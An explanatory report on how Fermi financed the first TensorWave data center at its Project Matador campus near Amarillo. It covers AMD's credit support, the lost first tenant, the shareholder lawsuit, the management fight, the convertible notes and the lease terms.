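# AMD's credit support for Fermi's Project Matador AI campus in Texas

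## What Project Matador is and how such a campus gets built

On 13 October 2026, the chip maker AMD agreed to provide credit support for the first data center at Project Matador, a campus of data centers and power plants that the developer Fermi is planning near Amarillo, Texas. Credit support, also called a guaranty or a backstop, is a stronger company's promise to cover specified obligations if a weaker one fails to. The building will have 222 megawatts of power. Its tenant is TensorWave, a young cloud company that uses only AMD chips and is partly owned by AMD.

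By then, Fermi already had land, permits, water, power equipment and fiber-optic lines, according to ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. Fermi still lacked the money to put up the building, and lenders were reluctant to provide it based on Fermi's or TensorWave's credit.

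### The site and its planned size

Project Matador is in Carson County, in the Texas Panhandle, beside Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. Fermi leases the land from the Texas Tech University System for 99 years. The lease began in September 2025, according to AJ Bell's *Fermi kicks off Matador build with 'strong' third-quarter foundation*.

The campus covers more than 5,000 acres, but published figures for its exact area differ. Inside Oil and Gas' *Fermi America to power Phase One of HyperGrid campus*, an account of a gas supply agreement from October 2025, gives 5,236 acres, or about 21 square kilometers. Rallies' *Fermi Secures $785M in Financing, Advances 2GW Power*, a summary of the company's results for early 2026, gives 7,500 acres, so Fermi may have added land after the October account. ServerNews gives 167 hectares, or about 413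 acres, which must be a mistake.

The planned size has grown too. In October 2025, Fermi (2025) described an 11-gigawatt private grid; the company now speaks of as much as 17 gigawatts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, and both units measure how fast a site can use electricity. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that the cloud company Firmus launched a data center in Melbourne that houses 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips on 42 megawatts. One gigawatt would supply about 24 buildings of that size, and 17 gigawatts about 400. The TensorWave building equals roughly five of them in power, or a little over 1 percent of the full plan, so headlines that attach the 17-gigawatt figure to the AMD agreement can mislead.

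Developers count a data center's megawatts in two ways. Facility power is all the electricity the site can draw, including what goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring. IT power is the part that reaches the computers. Fermi's 222 megawatts are facility power, although ServerNews labels them IT power. If cooling and other overhead took a fifth of the total, about 178 megawatts would reach the computers, and treating all 222 as IT power would overstate the computing capacity by a quarter.

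Fermi intends to generate electricity on the campus from gas, solar, wind and eventually nuclear plants. Electricity that a site produces and uses itself, without sending it through the public grid, is called behind-the-meter power. A developer that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for a utility to build a very large connection. However, Fermi has to finance power stations as well as buildings, and pay for much of the generating equipment before any tenant pays rent.

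### Landlord, tenant, chip supplier and lenders

Fermi Inc., which does business as Fermi America, is the campus's landlord and power supplier. Rick Perry, a former Texas governor and US energy secretary, founded the company in 2025 with Toby Neugebauer, its first chief executive. Its shares have traded in New York and London since that October. Fermi wants long leases with tenants who will certainly pay, because a developer can borrow against that income.

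TensorWave is a neocloud, a young cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips. It competes with the hyperscalers, the few very large technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run their own data centers around the world. TensorWave announced new investment in June 2026 to buy more AMD hardware, according to Mujtaba's *AMD's Instinct MI355X Snags a $350 Million Customer as TensorWave Doubles Down* (2026), and it needs a data center with enough power to run that hardware. The company is small for the lease it has signed. Its installed capacity in November was 35 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), an analysis of a contract TensorWave won that month. The first Fermi building alone has more than six times as much power.

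AMD designs the chips and competes with Nvidia, the market leader, for every large cluster. It stands to sell TensorWave, the tenant, thousands of processors for the site if it is built. AMD is therefore TensorWave's supplier, one of its shareholders and now the guarantor of the project.

The lenders are banks, private credit funds and specialist finance companies. However well Project Matador does, they get back only their loans and the agreed interest, while Fermi's shareholders can grow rich and AMD can sell more chips. If the project fails, the lenders can lose most of what they lent. They therefore focus on what could go wrong and are less persuaded than shareholders by the prospect of growth.

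### From bare land to rent

A campus is speculative when the developer starts work before anyone has promised to use it. The money for this early stage comes mainly from the developer's shareholders, since there is no income yet to repay a loan. Fermi raised $785 million before costs when it listed its shares, according to AJ Bell. It then assembled the local agreements that a site needs. Fermi (2025) announced that in October 2025 Carson County approved a ten-year tax abatement and the city of Amarillo agreed to supply up to 2.5 million gallons of water a day for 20 years, at twice the rate local taxpayers pay. By May 2026 the company had a state air permit for 6 gigawatts of generation and had applied for 5 more. Together these account for the roughly 11 gigawatts of permitted capacity that Fermi (2026) said it was advancing in its first-quarter report. The agreements and permits make the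 land more useful but don't produce revenue.

Next the developer needs a tenant to sign a binding lease. Companies often begin with a letter of intent, which records what both sides hope to do but usually leaves either free to walk away. Fermi's first prospective tenant had an investment-grade credit rating but signed only a non-binding letter, and later withdrew. Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant* reports that in November 2025 Fermi still hoped to begin vertical construction (erecting buildings, as opposed to grading the ground and laying pipes) by the end of the year, if it first completed a definitive lease. The TensorWave lease did not come until August 2026. Fermi expects it to bring in $6.5 billion over 15 years.

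The value of that sum depends on the tenant's ability to pay it, so a bank examines the tenant's accounts, customers and other debts before lending. A tenant that does not pass can offer a large deposit or find a stronger company to guarantee its payments. TensorWave and Fermi had a lease but no guarantor, and in September they moved the lease's closing date to 31 October while talks about a guaranty continued (Fermi, 2026).

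Once the developer has a lease and a creditworthy payer, it can seek a construction loan. For a campus this is usually project finance, a loan secured by a single project and repaid from that project's income. The developer puts the building and its lease into a separate company, which takes out the loan. In late 2025 Fermi was negotiating $4 billion of such debt on nonrecourse terms. According to Bisnow, a nonrecourse lender can recover its losses only from the project it financed, not from the developer's other assets. This protects Fermi's shareholders, but it also means the lender must be satisfied with the lease.

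Equipment loans work differently, and Fermi obtained them long before it had a tenant. Converge Digest's *fermi america tops 865m in turbine financing for project matador* describes a $165 million facility for six gas turbines, the third such loan in two months, which brought the total to more than $865 million. These loans are warehouse financing, in which a lender pays for machines that take years to arrive so that the developer can reserve them early. Lenders were probably willing because turbines can be resold. Demand for them is strong and they can be moved by truck, whereas an empty data center outside Amarillo would be worth very little to a bank that repossessed it.

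During construction, the lender normally pays out the loan in stages as the contractor finishes each part of the work. Interest builds up while there is still no rent, so delay is expensive. Fermi has scheduled the TensorWave building to enter service in the second half of 2027. Once the tenant moves in, the owner uses the rent to pay running costs first, then interest and repayments on the loan, and keeps what is left. Many developers then replace the construction loan with a longer, cheaper one, because there is no longer a risk that the building won't be finished.

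The steps overlap in practice. Fermi ordered turbines before it had found a tenant, and site work began while it was still negotiating. But lenders tend to wait for the lease and the proof of payment before making large loans for buildings, and Fermi had reached that point in the autumn of 2026.

### Why lenders want an investment-grade name

Credit rating agencies grade companies by how likely they are to repay their debts. Grades of BBB- or higher on S&P's scale are investment grade, and many banks and insurers can lend freely only to borrowers in that range. AMD is rated investment grade, but TensorWave and Fermi are not.

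Nishball and colleagues examined how much weight lenders put on this in a July 2026 article published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that lenders to neoclouds at the time required either a contract with an investment-grade hyperscaler or a backstop from one before they would provide debt. The article deals mainly with loans for chips, which are separate from the loan for a building, but the same reasoning applies because both loans depend on the same neocloud staying solvent.

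This is partly because lenders find the business hard to judge. To assess a neocloud on its own, a bank would have to forecast chip rental prices, the resale value of hardware that ages quickly, and demand for AI services that have only a few years of history. If Meta or Microsoft backs the contract, the bank can skip most of that work and assess only whether that company will pay.

Lenders size a loan by its debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a project generates in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. Nvidia runs its own backstop program for chip loans. Nishball and colleagues report that banks want a ratio of at least 1.3 on these loans, calculated as if the backstop were the only source of revenue. This typically yields a loan of 70 to 80 percent of the value of the equipment, and shareholders pay for the rest. Without a backstop, the project might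 have no cash flow if other revenue failed, and then it could not support a loan of any size.

A guarantor also lowers the interest rate. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, paid 5.9 percent on part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta's credit, about 0.9 percentage points more than the yield on Meta's own five-year bonds. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, backed only by its own credit, yielded about 10 percent. Nishball and colleagues interpret the 0.9-point difference as the market's price for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to carry out the project. In their model of a typical cluster, raising the cost of funds from 5.62 to 10 percent cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent.

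A hypothetical data center that earns $130 million a year after running costs could afford $100 million a year in debt payments at a coverage ratio of 1.3. Spread evenly over 15 years, those payments would repay a loan of about $970 million at 6 percent interest, but only about $760 million at 10 percent. A developer whose weaker credit meant borrowing at the higher rate would have to raise about $210 million more from shareholders for the same building, if it could borrow at all.

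Nishball and colleagues describe a further difficulty for young neoclouds, which must secure capital, a customer contract and a data center at the same time. Shareholders want to see customers and lenders in place before they invest. Customers want evidence that the neocloud can pay the deposits on its equipment. Data center owners want a tenant that already has capital and a customer. Fermi, the landlord at Project Matador, is also a new company and could not easily borrow for the building without a tenant that had proven it could pay. TensorWave would find that hard to prove without a data center to earn revenue from.

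The length of the lease adds to the problem. TensorWave has committed to Fermi for 15 years, but contracts between neoclouds and their big customers most commonly run for five. Even a neocloud that was fully booked on opening day would have to find new customers, and probably buy new chips, at least twice before the lease ended. A bank that lends against the whole term has to be confident that TensorWave's business will still be sound in the late 2030s, or rely on credit support from another party.

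The SemiAnalysis article describes ways around the requirement. Private equity firms sometimes sponsor a neocloud and bring the parties together. Chips were scarce enough in mid-2026 that some neoclouds asked customers to prepay as much as the entire value of a contract, which can fund a cluster without a bank. SemiAnalysis also sells advice and risk models to lenders, so it has a commercial interest in the view that lenders need help to look past the guarantor. Still, the alternatives looked poor for Fermi. It had $243 million in cash at the end of March 2026, a small fraction of the $4 billion it had sought to borrow. Selling new shares would have diluted existing owners heavily, since the price had fallen from about $25 to $3.16 in the year to 14 October. Unsecured borrowing looked little better, since a top neocloud paid 10 percent and smaller companies with shorter records could expect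 to pay more.

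## From founding to a change of management, January 2025 to July 2026

Fermi's difficulty in borrowing began in its first year, when it went public while its only prospective tenant had signed nothing binding. The company was founded on 10 January 2025 as Fermi LLC, a private company in Texas, according to one of its later quarterly reports. Asianet Newsable's *Fermi stock makes a strong debut on Nasdaq* names Rick Perry's son, Griffin Perry, as a third founder alongside his father and Neugebauer. Nuclear News' *CEO and CFO of Fermi America step down* (2026) lists a fourth founder, Miles Everson, the first chief financial officer.

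Some of Fermi's earliest funding came from loans secured by the turbines it planned to buy. The lenders could exchange their loans for a stake in the company. According to Fermi, all of them did, and their 58.4 million units became ordinary shares when the company prepared to list.

### The listing and the letter of intent

Fermi's shares began trading on 1 October 2025, less than nine months after its founding. The company sold 32.5 million shares at $21 each, near the top of its marketed price range, and raised $682.5 million. The banks running the sale then bought another 4.9 million shares under an option. After the banks' fees, Fermi received $745.6 million in total, according to its first annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026).

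Reuters valued the company at $12.5 billion at the offer price and called it unusual for a company under a year old with no revenue to list at more than $10 billion. Matt Kennedy of the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital told Reuters that the sale reflected a "gold rush" in AI infrastructure. The shares closed their first day at $32.53, up 55 percent, valuing Fermi at about $19.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Rick Perry's REIT Fermi Surges 55% After $683 Million IPO* (2025). Every later share price listed in Fermi's annual report is below that first-day close.

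Fermi listed as a real estate investment trust, a type of property company that pays little or no corporate tax if it distributes at least 90 percent of its taxable income to shareholders. It had no taxable income to distribute. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (Lupia, 2026), filed by the shareholder Salvatore Lupia, quotes at length from the prospectus for Fermi's share offering. In the prospectus, Fermi said it expected its first rent in 2027. It did not expect rent to cover all its costs and investment until it had completed the last phase of the campus, which includes most of the planned nuclear reactors. Until then it would depend on selling shares, borrowing, and advance payments from tenants.

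The prospective tenant had signed its letter of intent on 19 September 2025, twelve days before trading began. The letter described a 20-year lease that the tenant could renew four times for five years each. Fermi would build 12 powered shells, which are buildings with an electricity supply that the tenant fits out with its own equipment. Together the shells would have more than one gigawatt of power. The lease would be triple-net, so the tenant would pay property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The two sides were also negotiating a prepayment, which Fermi would credit against the rent over six years and might have to return if the deal went wrong.

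Besides rent, Fermi needed this tenant to help it finance and start construction. Its prospectus said it expected project loans and tenant prepayments, once it had a lease, to help cover the full cost of the equipment with the longest delivery times. It also counted prepayments among its sources of funds for the following twelve months. Under its ground lease with Texas Tech, Fermi could not start the first phase of construction until it had a signed lease with a hyperscaler and firm financing. It warned investors that it had no binding contract with any tenant and only one letter of intent.

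### The lost advance and the shareholder lawsuit

In early November 2025, Fermi and the prospective tenant signed an Advance in Aid of Construction Agreement. The tenant would pay up to $150 million toward roads, pipes, power lines and other shared infrastructure before it moved in, provided that Fermi met certain conditions. The tenant was still not obliged to rent anything. The maximum payment was about a fifth of what Fermi had raised from its listing. Fermi called the agreement "a pivotal milestone" in a letter to shareholders on 10 November.

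The letter of intent's exclusivity period, which barred Fermi from negotiating with rivals, ended at midnight on 9 December. Fermi then opened talks with several other companies. On 11 December the tenant told Fermi it was ending the agreement, and Fermi announced this the next morning in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fermi had not drawn any of the $150 million, and it said it was still negotiating a lease with the same tenant. It did not give a reason for the tenant's decision in the filing. The timing suggests that the end of exclusivity played a part, although the tenant may have been dissatisfied with the site or the terms for some time.

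Fermi's filings call this company only the "First Tenant". Neugebauer later said that it was Amazon.

On the day of the announcement, the shares fell $5.16, or 33.8 percent, to $10.09. That removed about $3 billion from Fermi's market value, some 20 times the $150 million advance. Investors evidently cared more about the lease that was supposed to follow the advance than about the advance itself. They had already been losing confidence, since the shares had dropped more than half from their first-day close before the tenant pulled out.

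Lupia filed his lawsuit on 5 January 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. He sued on behalf of everyone who bought shares in the offering, or bought Fermi's securities between 1 October and 11 December 2025. The defendants are Fermi, Neugebauer, Everson, both Perrys, four other directors or nominees, and the ten banks that sold the shares. Lupia alleges that Fermi overstated tenant demand, hid how far construction depended on one tenant's money, and failed to disclose a significant risk that this tenant would withdraw the money.

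The suit brings claims under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The 1933 Act lets investors recover losses if the documents for a share offering were materially misleading, without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. The claims under the 1934 Act also cover Fermi's later statements, but they are much harder to win because investors must show that the defendants knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Lupia bases his case largely on Fermi's filings and press releases and on news reports.

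Fermi says the claims are without merit and that it will defend itself vigorously. The warnings in its prospectus help its case, particularly against the charge that it hid its dependence on one tenant, because Fermi had told investors that nearly all its early revenue would come from that company. Fermi is more vulnerable on demand. The prospectus described "advanced discussions" with a select group of anchor tenants, yet in December Fermi said it had begun talks with several other candidates only after the exclusivity period ended. Both statements could be true if the earlier talks had lapsed or involved different companies, but Fermi would have to explain the discrepancy to a court.

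The suit is still a proposed class action, meaning that Lupia asks to represent the other shareholders but needs a judge's approval. Fermi reported in March 2026 that the suit was pending and said that it could not estimate the possible loss. *Lupia v. Fermi Inc. et al* (2026), the case page on the legal news service Law360, lists no ruling.

### Work pauses and the founder leaves

In early February 2026, Fermi stopped most further work on the site. In its annual report, Fermi describes this as a strategic pause while it waited for its state air permit, which arrived on 25 February. It also attributes the delays more broadly to its lack of a lease. Mainly for that reason, it dropped the target it had given investors at the listing, which was to have about 1.1 gigawatts of power running by the end of 2026.

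The permit alone cannot explain the halt. In early May, more than two months after Fermi received the permit, Bloomberg's *Panhandle Nuclear AI Project Stalls, CEO Fired* (2026) still described the project as stalled and reported that months of negotiations had not secured a single client. Fermi maintained that month that construction was on schedule, according to Morningstar's *Fermi reports "uptick" in interest at Project Matador energy campus*, but the company had delayed that schedule in March.

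Texas Tech had also raised questions about the project's future. On 30 March the university system signed an agreement with Fermi confirming its commitment to the campus. In return, Fermi agreed to pay $2 million of rent early and to set aside another $9 million by the end of the year. The same day, Fermi reported a loss of $486.4 million for 2025 in its annual report. It had used less cash than that, because the loss includes $132.7 million of share-based pay and large charges related to its early financing.

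Neugebauer left as chief executive on Friday 17 April 2026. Everson resigned as finance chief two days later, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fermi America's CEO and CFO exit within days of each other* (2026). The shares fell by as much as 31 percent in after-hours trading that Friday, according to Energy Connects' *Fermi Shares Plunge After Announcing Departure of CEO* (2026). Jacobo Ortiz, the chief operating officer, and Anna Bofa, a board observer, temporarily took over the chief executive's duties. The following Monday, Fermi appointed a new chair, Marius Haas, and described the changes as the start of "Fermi 2.0", a move from start-up to established company. It gave no reason for either departure, according to Alliance News' *Fermi shares plummet as CEO and CFO step down; appoints new chair* (2026).

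Both men were to remain directors. On 30 April, however, Fermi amended its earlier SEC filing to say that it had terminated Neugebauer's employment for cause. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form 8-K* (2026), Fermi alleged that his conduct had violated his employment agreement and said that the termination automatically removed him from the board.

Quartr's *Fermi (FRMI) Proxy filing summary* (2026), which summarizes a document Fermi filed in June, gives more detail on the company's accusations: a lack of transparency, unauthorized communications and inappropriate conduct. Neugebauer called his removal "misguided", according to Munks's *Fermi ex-CEO Neugebauer calls removal from board 'misguided'* (2026). On 1 May he sued in the Texas Business Court. He argued that Fermi had wrongfully dismissed him and that, under Texas law and the company's governing documents, only shareholders could remove him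 as a director, according to Bloomberg's *Fermi Co-Founder Neugebauer Sues Over His Ousting in Texas* (2026).

### The contest for the board

Neugebauer was also Fermi's largest shareholder, as he pointed out in *THE MARKET HAS SPOKEN* (Neugebauer, 2026). He tried to use that position to call a special meeting of shareholders, where he wanted to enlarge the board and fill the new seats with his own nominees, including himself. He also wanted an independent board to carry out a strategic review, the usual term for a company's search for a buyer or merger partner. In *Toby Neugebauer Files Definitive Proxy Solicitation Materials* (Neugebauer, 2026), he argued that without the meeting, directors whom shareholders had never elected could make irreversible decisions for them. His complaint had some basis, because Fermi had held no annual meeting since its listing.

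The board replied on 6 May that the former chief executive was trying to take control of the company and that his request for shareholders' support was not valid, according to *Fermi rejects ex-CEO takeover bid* (Alliance News, 2026). By June it was asking shareholders to withdraw their signatures from his call for a meeting. A committee of independent directors unanimously opposed his plans, saying they could destroy value, weaken the protections for other shareholders and harm ongoing negotiations. The concern about negotiations was plausible, because a company considering a 20-year lease would want to know who would be running its landlord. But a prospective tenant would have had the same worry for as long as the board and the company's largest shareholder were in court, whichever side was right.

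The two sides also fought over Fermi's bylaws, which the company had changed by mid-May. Neugebauer objected to one that required a 70 percent supermajority. In *Neugebauer Asks* (Neugebauer, 2026), a press release of 1 July, he said that the Texas Business Court had ordered Fermi to produce documents and testimony about its reasons for this rule, and that the company dropped its own lawsuit a few days later. He took this as a sign that the directors did not want to testify under oath, but a company can have other reasons to drop a suit, including its cost.

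Everson left the board in July after a dispute over access to company records. In September, Neugebauer was still pressing for an independent strategic review ahead of the annual meeting on 30 October (Neugebauer, 2026, *Fermi Founder Parties File Formal Proposal for Independent Strategic Review*).

### The 90-day plan and the convertible notes

On 14 May 2026 the new leadership gave itself 90 days to hire a permanent chief executive and sign a binding lease, according to Bloomberg's *Fermi Plans to Hire New CEO and Secure Tenant Within 90 Days* (2026). It said it was talking to hyperscalers, neoclouds and other large users of computing. Haas added that the plan included careful cash management. On 13 August Fermi (2026) announced that it had met all five of the plan's objectives. It listed a first tenant, TensorWave; a chief executive, Lee McIntire; a strategic alliance and new contractors;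 the arrival of three large turbines; and more than $431 million of new capital. Fermi had nominated McIntire as a director when it listed its shares.

Fermi urgently needed cash. On 1 April Fermi (2026) had announced an unsecured loan of up to $156.25 million from a fund managed by Yorkville Advisors, which Fermi could draw in stages until October. Even so, in a May filing that Equibles quotes, the company acknowledged conditions that raised substantial doubt about whether it could continue as a going concern, meaning a business able to pay its debts over the coming year. It concluded that its plans removed the doubt. They relied on the Yorkville loan, its remaining cash, unused equipment loans and the freedom to postpone spending until it had tenants. Fermi could therefore survive for a while by building slowly, but this would not bring in rent any sooner.

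In July Fermi turned to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. It priced $375 million of them on 9 July, and the banks handling the sale used an option to take another $56.25 million, bringing the total to $431.25 million (Fermi, *Current Report (Form 8-K)*, 2026). The notes pay 5 percent interest and mature in July 2031. Holders can exchange each $1,000 of notes for about 105 shares. That works out to $9.52 a share, 30 percent above the stock's 9 July closing price of $7.32.

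Five percent was a low rate for a company in Fermi's position. In March, an affiliate of Beal Bank had charged it 12 percent on a loan for gas turbines, even though the turbines secured the loan. The notes were unsecured, but buyers accepted less interest because they would profit if the shares rose far enough.

Converting the notes into stock would dilute existing shareholders, meaning they would own a smaller share of the company. If every noteholder converted at the initial rate, Fermi would issue about 45.3 million shares, compared with 630 million outstanding in March. An investor with 10 percent of the company would then own about 9.3 percent. Noteholders get better terms after certain events, such as some takeovers, and Fermi could then have to issue as many as 58.9 million shares.

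At a Fermi share price of $12, noteholders could exchange $431 million of debt for shares worth about $544 million. Their $113 million gain would come at the expense of the other shareholders. To limit that loss, Fermi spent $34.5 million of the proceeds on capped calls, contracts under which banks pay Fermi for any rise in its share price between $9.52 and $14.64, on the same number of shares that the notes cover. At $12, the banks' payment would offset the noteholders' entire gain. At $20, the noteholders would gain about $475 million and the banks would pay about $232 million, leaving the other shareholders to bear the remaining $243 million.

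| Share price at conversion | Noteholders' gain | Banks pay Fermi | Cost left to shareholders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $9.52 or less | none | none | none from conversion |
| $12 | $113 million | $113 million | none |
| $20 | $475 million | $232 million | $243 million |

Fermi told investors that they would face no dilution until the shares reached $14.64. Apart from the $34.5 million Fermi paid for this protection, that fairly describes what happens on conversion, but not what happens if the shares do badly. Below $9.52, noteholders have no reason to convert, and Fermi has to repay the $431.25 million in 2031. Raising that sum by selling stock at $3.16, the price in mid-October 2026, would require about 136 million new shares, three times as many as conversion would create. If the company fails, noteholders rank ahead of shareholders but behind lenders with claims on the turbines.

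Fermi's shares fell almost 16 percent on news of the note sale, to $6.18 in after-hours trading on 9 July, according to Webull. Part of such a drop often comes from note buyers betting against the shares to protect themselves if the price falls.

After fees and the capped calls, Fermi had about $382 million for general corporate purposes. This was enough to keep the company going while it finished negotiating with a tenant, but it was far less than the construction loan Fermi had sought in late 2025.

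## The TensorWave lease and the search for a guarantor, August to September 2026

Fermi signed its first binding lease on 10 August 2026, two days before the 90-day deadline it had set itself in May. TensorWave agreed to rent one data center at Project Matador for 15 years. Both companies expected a financially stronger company to guarantee the lease, but that company had not signed anything, and Fermi could not raise the construction loan until it did.

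The deadline may explain the order of events, since waiting for the guarantor would have meant missing it.

### What the two companies signed

The lease is between subsidiaries of the two companies, Fermi Campus 1 LLC and TensorWave TEX1 LLC, according to Alliance News' *Fermi shares jump on first binding Matador lease agreement* (2026). Fermi is to provide a building with 222 megawatts of total facility power and hand it over in phases from the second half of 2027. TensorWave starts paying rent on each part as Fermi finishes it. On a call with analysts on 13 August, Anna Bofa, by then Fermi's chief commercial officer, said she expected the first rent around the end of September 2027 or soon after, according to Fermi's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

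The building is turnkey, meaning that the landlord supplies everything except the computers. Rob Masson, Fermi's finance chief, said Fermi would install equipment including switchgear, battery storage, chilled water and liquid cooling. Fermi had planned to do less for its first prospective tenant, which was going to fit out powered shells itself. Fermi had never built a data center of either kind, so it intended to hire an experienced contractor, which it did not name. Its chair, Marius Haas, said that turnkey buildings would not be the usual model for later tenants.

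Fermi's executives often described the agreement by its largest possible size. Haas told analysts that Fermi had signed a binding agreement "representing up to 650 megawatts of power". TensorWave has committed to only about a third of that. The rest consists of expansion rights, which give TensorWave the option to lease two more data centers. TensorWave's law firm, Foley & Lardner, was more careful, writing in *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* that these rights would bring the total above 650 megawatts "if exercised".

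| Part of the agreement | Facility power | TensorWave's commitment |
|---|---:|---|
| First building, 15 years | 222 MW | Binding, subject to closing |
| Two five-year renewals of that lease | 222 MW | Optional |
| Two more buildings | about 430 MW | Optional |

A lender would give little weight to the optional parts, because TensorWave can decline them at no stated cost. They could also burden Fermi. The three phases together would occupy a 330-acre site, and if Fermi has to reserve the land and future power for TensorWave, it can't promise them to anyone else. It is unclear how long Fermi would have to do so. A Mizuho analyst asked on the call when the expansion rights expire, and Bofa replied that they do not, but she immediately moved on to the guaranty and may have misunderstood the question.

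BofA also thought the rights could let hyperscalers rent space at Project Matador through TensorWave, which might be quicker than negotiating a new lease with Fermi. That would bring a financially stronger company's money into the project, but TensorWave would be the intermediary and would presumably keep part of the rent.

### What the rent covers

Fermi expects about $6.5 billion from the first 15 years of the lease. Spread evenly, that is about $433 million a year, or $1.95 million per megawatt of facility power. The first year will bring in less because TensorWave will not have the whole building from the start.

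TensorWave will pay a base rent for the building, a fixed charge for the power supply, and a variable charge for the energy it uses. Fermi passes the variable charge on in full, so TensorWave pays for any increase in natural gas prices. Masson said that Fermi therefore had no reason to hedge against higher fuel prices.

Paul Golding, an analyst at Macquarie, asked what made up the $6.5 billion. Bofa described the three charges without saying which of them the total included. The total probably covers the base rent and the fixed power charge but not the fuel, since Fermi and Foley & Lardner both describe it as contracted revenue and nobody can know in 2026 what gas will cost in 2040. If so, TensorWave will pay more than $433 million a year. A building drawing 222 megawatts around the clock uses about 1.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so fuel at an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour would add about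 $58 million a year.

The price looks high beside an earlier lease of the same length. In June 2025 the developer Applied Digital said that CoreWeave would lease 250 megawatts at its campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, for about 15 years and $7 billion. That comes to $1.87 million per megawatt a year, slightly less than TensorWave's figure, but Applied Digital was counting only IT power. If a fifth of Fermi's 222 megawatts goes to cooling and other overhead, TensorWave is paying about $2.4 million for each megawatt that reaches its computers, about 30 percent more than CoreWeave. Fermi's fixed power charge probably accounts for part of the gap, because Fermi has to recover the cost of its own turbines, while Applied Digital takes electricity from the grid. TensorWave may also have paid extra for early delivery, or because it seemed a riskier tenant.

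Masson would not give a profit margin or a total construction cost, but he said the project would fall within market ranges of $3 million to $4 million per megawatt for power equipment and $10 million to $12 million per megawatt for a turnkey data center. For 222 megawatts, the total would be $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion. Masson did not specify whether the data center range refers to IT power. If it does, the total would be lower. Fermi had already paid for some of the generating equipment.

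Fermi could cover only a small part of this itself. Its second-quarter results showed $91.7 million in cash at the end of June, including $29.2 million that was restricted, and $520 million of debt. The convertible notes brought in about $382 million more in July. All of its cash and the note proceeds together would have paid for no more than about a sixth of the work on the TensorWave building.

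### TensorWave as a credit risk

TensorWave was three years old when it signed the lease. Its founders, who include Darrick Horton, the chief executive, and Piotr Tomasik, the president, started it in Las Vegas in 2023. In June 2026, it had one large cluster of 8,192 AMD chips online. That month it announced that it had raised $350 million from investors at a valuation of $1.55 billion (TensorWave, 2026). It named two AI companies, Fireworks AI and Luma AI, among its customers. Such customers are also young and would be hard for a bank to assess.

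Magnetar, an investment firm, and AMD Ventures, the chip maker's investment arm, co-led the June round, which three other investors joined. TensorWave did not say how much each contributed. The five investors together received about 23 percent of the company if the $1.55 billion valuation includes the new money, and about 18 percent if it does not. AMD must have bought less than that, though it may also hold shares from earlier rounds.

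TensorWave's June round was large for a company its age, but the $350 million would cover less than ten months of the average rent owed to Fermi, and TensorWave had raised it mainly to buy chips. The $6.5 billion lease commitment was more than four times investors' valuation of the company. TensorWave would have to pay most of the rent with revenue from customers it had not yet announced, and the building that would serve them still had to be built.

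TensorWave also has to fill the building with chips. Foley & Lardner expect it to hold tens of thousands of AMD's next-generation chips, several times as many as TensorWave had online in June. The lease doesn't cover the chips, so TensorWave will need separate loans for them, and those lenders will want their own claim on the same customer payments that TensorWave must use to pay its rent.

Other landlords may have claims too. TensorWave said in June that it had secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data center capacity, almost 60 times the 35 megawatts it was running in November. "Secured" can cover anything from a signed lease to an option, so the figure doesn't show how much the company owes. If TensorWave leased all of it at the price Fermi is charging, the rent would be about $3.9 billion a year. A bank lending against the Fermi lease would need to know how much of that rent TensorWave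 had promised to pay, and which landlord it would stop paying first if business was poor.

The lease's structure offers little extra protection. The tenant is TensorWave TEX1 LLC, and companies often set up such subsidiaries to hold a single lease and few other assets. Fermi could ask TensorWave, the parent company, to guarantee the rent, but lenders would then be relying on TensorWave's own finances, which were already the problem.

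Fermi gave other reasons for choosing TensorWave from about a dozen prospective customers and partners. Bofa said TensorWave could decide quickly, its need for computing would grow in step with Fermi's power supply, and it had connections to both chip makers and the companies that use their chips. Fermi had first tried, however, to sign a company with an investment-grade rating, whose own promise to pay would have satisfied most banks. TensorWave was a willing tenant, but Fermi had to find the credit elsewhere.

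### What a guaranty would change

According to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan for AI hardware had an effective interest rate of 7 percent, compared with 9 to 11 percent for most of the loans that CoreWeave guaranteed itself. Fermi's loans for turbines and other equipment had rates between 12.3 and 16.9 percent.

These loans give an idea of what a guarantor would be worth to Fermi, although they are not for buildings and the CoreWeave loans run for much less than 15 years. Suppose that Fermi had no running costs and could use the full $433 million a year to support a loan, and that lenders wanted the coverage ratio of 1.3 that banks require for chip loans. Fermi could then pay lenders about $333 million a year. Over 15 years, that would repay a loan of about $3.0 billion at 7 percent interest, but only $2.2 billion at 12.3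 percent. The larger loan would cover the low end of Masson's cost range, while the smaller one would fall at least $650 million short. Running costs would reduce the amount Fermi could borrow in both cases.

Even the smaller loan assumes that a bank would count on TensorWave's rent without a guarantor.

Fermi said it had lined up the kind of guarantor that banks wanted. On the August call, Haas described the guarantor as a leading provider of IT infrastructure, and Bofa said it had an investment-grade rating and that its guaranty would last for all 15 years. The guaranty would outlast the usual five-year customer contract.

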